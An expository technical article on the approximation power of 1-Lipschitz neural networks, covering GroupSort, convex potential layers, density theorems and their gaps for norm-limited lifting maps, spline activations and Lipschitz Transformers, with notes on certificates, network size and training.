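Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, studied networks without skip connections whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1. They proved that such a network with ReLU activations and one output must be linear if its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. No layer can lengthen the gradient as it passes backwards through the network. Each ReLU sets the gradient entries of inactive neurons to zero, which shortens the gradient unless those entries were already zero. So every neuron that affects the output must be active everywhere, which makes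 the network linear. These ReLU networks therefore cannot compute |x|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0.

The loss also occurs in training. When Anil and colleagues trained two digit classifiers with a Lipschitz limit of 10, the ReLU network reached a constant of only about 8. In contrast, a single convex potential layer can compute |x| exactly.

The theorem only rules out exact representation, and a deep plain ReLU network can come close to |x| on a bounded interval. The network first maps x to the point (x, 0) in the plane. One layer can then project every point on one side of a chosen line onto that line, by rotating the plane and applying ReLU to one coordinate, with a large bias on the other so that ReLU does not clip it. If the line makes a small angle θ with the ray of positive x, the projection turns this ray by θ and multiplies its length by cos θ, and it can leave the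 ray of negative x unchanged. After n layers with θ = 180°/n, the ray of positive x lies on top of the ray of negative x. The result is |x| for negative x and cosⁿ(180°/n)·x for positive x. This slope is 0.78 with 20 layers and 0.95 with 100, and it tends to 1 as n grows.

Approximation can fail when the weights are constrained in other norms. *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks* (Neumayer, Goujon et al., 2022) considers ReLU networks in which the absolute values in each row of a weight matrix add up to at most 1. Along any coordinate axis, the slope of such a network changes by at most 2 in total, whatever its depth. A zigzag with slopes 1, −1 and 1 has a total change of 4, so these networks cannot approximate it arbitrarily well.

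### Maxima and minima are enough

The classical Stone–Weierstrass theorem builds approximations by adding and multiplying functions, but sums and products of 1-Lipschitz functions need not be 1-Lipschitz. Maxima and minima always are. Anil and colleagues therefore use a version called the Restricted Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which has two conditions:

- The family is a lattice, meaning that whenever it contains f and g, it also contains max(f, g) and min(f, g).
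- The family separates points. For any two distinct inputs x and y and any numbers a and b with |a − b| ≤ ‖x − y‖, it contains a function with value a at x and b at y.

A family of 1-Lipschitz functions on a compact set that meets both conditions is dense.

To see why, let f be the target and ε the tolerance. For every pair x, y, the family contains a function that equals f at both points. For fixed x, each of these functions is above f − ε near its y, and by compactness finitely many such neighbourhoods cover the set. The maximum of the corresponding functions, gₓ, is above f − ε everywhere and equals f at x. Each gₓ is below f + ε near x, so again finitely many neighbourhoods cover the set, and the minimum of the corresponding gₓ is within ε of f everywhere.

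Anil and colleagues applied the theorem to networks with GroupSort, an activation that sorts neurons in groups. To get the maximum of two networks, they run the networks side by side, sort the two outputs and keep the larger. Each row of the first weight matrix has length at most 1, and in later matrices the absolute values in each row add up to at most 1. These limits make every neuron a 1-Lipschitz function of the input, and they still hold when two networks run side by side. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (Tanielian, Sangnier and Biau, 2020) shows that GroupSort networks with constrained weights can represent every Lipschitz piecewise linear function exactly.

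The proof fails if the limit is on the spectral norm, which is the usual choice for ℓ2 certificates. Stacking two copies of a matrix vertically multiplies its spectral norm by √2, so the first layer of the combined network can exceed the limit. Anil and colleagues left this case open, although in their experiments they found no 1-Lipschitz function that these networks failed to approximate.

### The density theorem for convex potential layers

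Murari and colleagues proved density for residual networks of the form

v · Φ_L(… Φ₁(Qx + q) …).

The affine map x ↦ Qx + q lifts the input into the hidden dimension. Each Φ is a layer x ↦ x − hWσ(Wᵀx + b), where σ is ReLU, ‖W‖ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ h ≤ 2, and v is a unit vector. Width, depth and the norm of Q are unlimited, but the family includes only networks that are 1-Lipschitz as a whole.

Separating points requires no layers. The affine function with slope (a − b)/‖x − y‖ along the line from y to x, and a suitable constant term, takes the required values a at x and b at y. Its slope is at most 1 in absolute value.

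For the lattice condition, let f and g be two networks in the family with output vectors v₁ and v₂. A single network can compute max(f, g) as follows.

1. Add identity layers to the shallower network until the depths match.
2. Put the two hidden vectors on top of each other. The combined weight matrix of each layer has the two original matrices as diagonal blocks, so its norm is the larger of theirs. Rescaling the weights gives both blocks the same step size.
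3. Add a layer that projects each half onto its output vector, which leaves the hidden vector (f·v₁, g·v₂). The matrix of this projection is symmetric with eigenvalues 0 and 1, so one ReLU layer can compute it.
4. Add a one-neuron layer with w = (−v₁, v₂)/√2, b = 0 and h = 2. The neuron computes (g − f)/√2. If g is larger, the layer adds (g − f)·v₁ to the first half and subtracts (g − f)·v₂ from the second, which swaps the two values. Otherwise it does nothing.

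The hidden vector is now (max(f, g)·v₁, min(f, g)·v₂), and its inner product with the output vector (v₁, 0) is max(f, g). The last layer applies the fold that sorts two numbers to the outputs of the two networks.

Murari and colleagues also show that the family contains every piecewise affine 1-Lipschitz function. Such a function can be written as a maximum of minima of affine functions, each with a slope vector of length at most 1. The lifting map computes all these affine functions as separate coordinates. Folds then take the minimum within each group, in parallel, followed by the maximum over the groups. With k groups of at most l functions each, this takes at most (l − 1) + (k − 1) layers.

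Density follows from this result too. Neumayer and colleagues construct a piecewise affine function through any set of sampled values of a 1-Lipschitz f without exceeding its Lipschitz constant. For each pair of sample points there is an affine function that matches f at both and has slope at most 1. For each sample point, take the maximum of the affine functions that pass through its value, and then take the minimum of these maxima over all sample points. If every input lies within ε/2 of a sample point, the result is within ε of f, since each of the two functions changes by at most ε/2 on the way to the nearest sample. (Murari and colleagues instead interpolate separately on small simplices and glue the pieces together. Neighbouring pieces need not agree on a shared face, but interpolating all the samples at once avoids the problem.)

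### The lifting map has no norm limit

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants isn't always enough to check that the whole network is 1-Lipschitz, because the product can be larger than the network's true constant. Let u be a unit vector and let Q have n rows, all equal to u. The lifting map then outputs n copies of u·x. With no further layers and v = (1, 0, …, 0), the network computes u·x, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. But ‖Q‖ = √n, so the product of the layers' constants is √n. For n = 100, a certificate based on this product has a tenth of the radius that the true constant would give.

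The same thing happens in the construction for piecewise affine functions, which needs one row for each affine function. If Q has n rows of norm 1 and the input has d dimensions, the squared singular values of Q sum to n and at most d of them are nonzero, so ‖Q‖ is at least √(n/d). The provable bound therefore gets worse as the approximation gets finer, while the true Lipschitz constant stays at most 1.

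Neumayer and colleagues point out that even plain ReLU networks are dense in the 1-Lipschitz functions if the only condition is that the whole network is 1-Lipschitz. They consider this of limited practical relevance because computing a network's Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. The theorem for residual networks has the same weakness but confines it to one matrix, because the rest of the network is 1-Lipschitz by construction.

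Convex potential networks used in practice limit the norm of the lifting map. Meunier and colleagues, for example, append zeros to the input, which is a map of norm 1. Murari and colleagues state that their theory does not give density for such networks. They suggest leaving Q free and penalizing gradients longer than 1 at sampled inputs during training, but this does not bound the gradient at other inputs, so the network would lose its certificate. Brau and colleagues cite the theorem as evidence that the residual term in CPL and SLL is sufficient for expressivity, without mentioning that it does not cover norm-limited lifting maps.

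### The remaining case is the GroupSort question again

For fully connected ReLU networks, the missing case is equivalent to the question about GroupSort that Anil and colleagues left open. On a bounded set of inputs, and with no limit on network size, networks of convex potential layers between zero-padding and truncation compute exactly the same functions as GroupSort networks whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1.

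One direction holds because, on a bounded set, a few ReLU layers can compute any linear map of norm at most 1, and folds can compute any sorting operation. Padding the input with zeros provides enough width.

For the other direction, a convex potential layer whose weights are rescaled so that ‖W‖ = 1 has the form x − 2Wσ(Wᵀx + b). Let C be the positive semidefinite square root of I − WᵀW, and let V be W stacked on top of C. Then VᵀV = WᵀW + C² = I, so V has orthonormal columns. Let z be x with k zeros appended. Since Vᵀz = Wᵀx, the first d entries of the larger layer z − 2Vσ(Vᵀz + b) are the original layer's output.

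The neurons of the larger layer do not interact. After an orthogonal change of coordinates, neuron i acts on one coordinate t alone and replaces it with

t − 2 max(t + bᵢ, 0) = −|t + bᵢ| − bᵢ.

The original layer is therefore a combination of linear maps of norm at most 1, biases and absolute values. Anil and colleagues show that the absolute value and GroupSort are equally expressive when the spectral norm of the weights is limited.

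A proof of density for either kind of network would therefore settle the question for the other, and so would a counterexample. Density with a norm-limited lifting map is plausible, because many experiments with GroupSort have not found a 1-Lipschitz function that the networks cannot approximate. These experiments don't prove density, since a failure to fit some function could be mistaken for a training problem.

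### Fixed width with constrained maps in between

In their other main theorem, Murari and colleagues constrain every matrix explicitly and fix the width at d + 3. The hidden vector consists of three numbers and a block of d numbers that can store a copy of the input. Each residual layer sorts the first two numbers, leaves the third unchanged, and may apply any convex potential layer to the block.

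The network applies affine maps between these layers. If the matrix of such a map is divided into blocks that match the four parts of the hidden vector, the spectral norms in each row of blocks must add up to at most 1. Each of the four parts of the lifting map must have spectral norm at most 1, and the absolute values of the entries of v must add up to at most 1.

The stored copy of x lets the network compute affine functions one at a time. For example, consider the maximum of the three planes a₁·x, a₂·x and a₃·x, with the same unit vectors 120 degrees apart as before. At x = (0, −2), the planes equal 0, −1.73 and 1.73. The lifting map writes 0 and −1.73 into the first two places, and the first layer puts the larger one first. The affine map then computes a₃·x from the stored input and writes 1.73 into the second place. The second layer sorts again, which leaves the maximum, 1.73, in the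 first place. For a maximum of minima, the third place holds the largest minimum so far. A function built from n affine functions takes n − 1 layers.

The network is 1-Lipschitz even though its affine maps can stretch some vectors by a factor of 2. The constraints keep each of the four parts of the hidden vector 1-Lipschitz as a function of the input, but the whole vector can move further than the input, so the residual layers may not mix the parts freely. For example, if the first two parts both equal t, a fold at a suitable angle turns (t, t) into (√2·t, 0) for positive t, which gives the first part a slope of √2.

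This architecture differs from the networks of 2021, and Murari and colleagues study it only in theory. They do not know whether it could still approximate every 1-Lipschitz function without the affine maps. Its advantage is that anyone can check the limits, so its outputs come with a valid certificate.

### Activations other than ReLU

The proofs use the fact that multiplying the input of ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. They also require that the identity, maximum and minimum can be built from the activation. Murari and colleagues expect the same results to hold for any activation with these properties, while tanh and the sigmoid would need different arguments.

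Neumayer and colleagues studied networks without skip connections that limit the norm of each weight matrix and use learnable splines, which are piecewise linear activations whose shape is trained for each neuron. They proved that networks using splines with three linear pieces can approximate every function that such networks can approximate with any other 1-Lipschitz activation that acts on each neuron separately. The key step is to write any piecewise linear 1-Lipschitz function of one variable as a composition of functions with at most three pieces each.

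With a spectral-norm limit on the weights, networks with spline activations are at least as expressive as GroupSort networks. A spline network can sort two numbers by rotating the plane by 45 degrees, so that the coordinates become (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, taking the absolute value of the second, and rotating back. Neumayer and colleagues know of no way to express spline networks with GroupSort, and they leave open whether spline networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function.

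Their result carries over to convex potential layers. If σ has slopes between 0 and 1, then t − 2σ(t) has slopes between −1 and 1, and every 1-Lipschitz function of one variable can be written this way. A layer with W = I and a separate σ for each neuron can therefore apply any 1-Lipschitz function to each coordinate. For example, if σ(t) is t clipped to the range from 0 to 1, the layer computes a zigzag with slopes 1, −1 and 1, which no single ReLU neuron can do.

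The argument with V also works for these activations, so convex potential layers with learned three-piece activations can approximate exactly the functions that spline networks with a spectral-norm limit can. No network with that limit and activations on separate neurons can approximate more. Learned activations are therefore a natural way to narrow the gap, though this doesn't prove that the layers can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function.

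### Several outputs

The density theorems above apply to functions with a single output, but a classifier has one output per class. For c outputs, Murari and colleagues approximate each component to within ε/√c and run the c networks in parallel. The combined function is within ε of the target, but it may not be 1-Lipschitz. Each component has Lipschitz constant at most 1, which guarantees only that the combined function's constant is at most √c, or about 3.16 for ten classes. *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026) has the same √c factor for parallel GroupSort networks, which it uses to solve differential equations.

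Certified radii shrink by a factor of only √2, rather than √c. If each logit is 1-Lipschitz but the full logit map may not be, the certified radius is the margin divided by 2 instead of √2. Ten parallel fixed-width networks, one per logit, could therefore approximate the logits of any 1-Lipschitz ten-class classifier and certify radii about 71% as large, minus a small amount for the approximation error.

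Anil and colleagues extend their GroupSort result to vector-valued functions without any loss, provided that distances between inputs and between outputs are both measured in the largest-coordinate norm. In that norm, a function is 1-Lipschitz exactly when each of its components is. This equivalence fails in the ℓ2 norm, and Brau and colleagues describe the general vector case as unknown.

### An extension to Transformers

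Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, extend the density theorem to Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A Transformer updates each query vector x using a collection of other vectors, the context. Standard attention is not Lipschitz, so they replace it with an explicit Euler step on the convex potential

log of the average of e^(x·Ay) over the context vectors y,

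where A is a trainable matrix. The gradient of this potential is a weighted mean of the vectors Ay, with larger weights on those most aligned with x, as in ordinary attention. The step is 1-Lipschitz in x if its length is at most 2 divided by the largest ‖Ay‖² among the allowed context vectors. Convex potential layers with ReLU take the place of the usual layers between attention steps.

Their theorem covers functions that are 1-Lipschitz in the query and change at a limited rate as the context changes, for contexts of any length. But as before, the output is a single number, the lifting map has no norm limit, and the family includes only networks that, as a whole, satisfy the Lipschitz conditions. The theorem therefore does not close the gap for norm-limited lifting maps.

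### Size and training

The density result does not bound the size of the network needed. With 15 × 15 = 225 sample points, the interpolation described above approximates any 1-Lipschitz function on the unit square to within 0.1. It uses 225 × 224 = 50,400 affine functions. The unlimited-width network then has 50,400 hidden coordinates and 447 layers, while the fixed-width network has five hidden coordinates and 50,399 layers.

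The number of sample points this construction needs grows very quickly with dimension. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.2 for every 1-Lipschitz function of a CIFAR-10 image would take more than 10^6,500 points, and an error of 0.2 is already as large as the whole margin that a 1-Lipschitz classifier needs for a certificate at radius 36/255. Useful classifiers are presumably much simpler than the worst 1-Lipschitz function, but the density theorems give no estimate of how much simpler.

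Tanielian and colleagues give upper bounds on the depth and size of GroupSort networks. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) studies how fast the error of ReLU networks can fall as they grow when the product of the layers' norms limits the Lipschitz constant. It notes that this computable limit restricts the networks more than a limit on the true constant does, and that an earlier error bound does not shrink as the network grows if the limit on the norms is fixed.

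Density also doesn't imply that training will find a good approximation. Anil and colleagues tested this on a task whose best solution is a cone, a function with slope 1 in every direction away from a point. A perfect network scores 1. The table gives scores for networks with 3 and 7 layers. MaxMin sorts neurons in pairs, and FullSort sorts a whole layer at once.

| Activation | 128 inputs, 3 layers | 128 inputs, 7 layers | 512 inputs, 3 layers | 512 inputs, 7 layers |
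|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

MaxMin and FullSort networks of unlimited size can compute the same functions, so a density theorem applies equally to both. At three layers and 512 inputs, however, MaxMin reached 0.72 and FullSort reached 1.00. The ranking can also reverse. Anil and colleagues report that FullSort is often harder to train than MaxMin, and on a task with CIFAR-10 images, sorting in groups of nine did worse than sorting in groups of four when they used spectral normalization.
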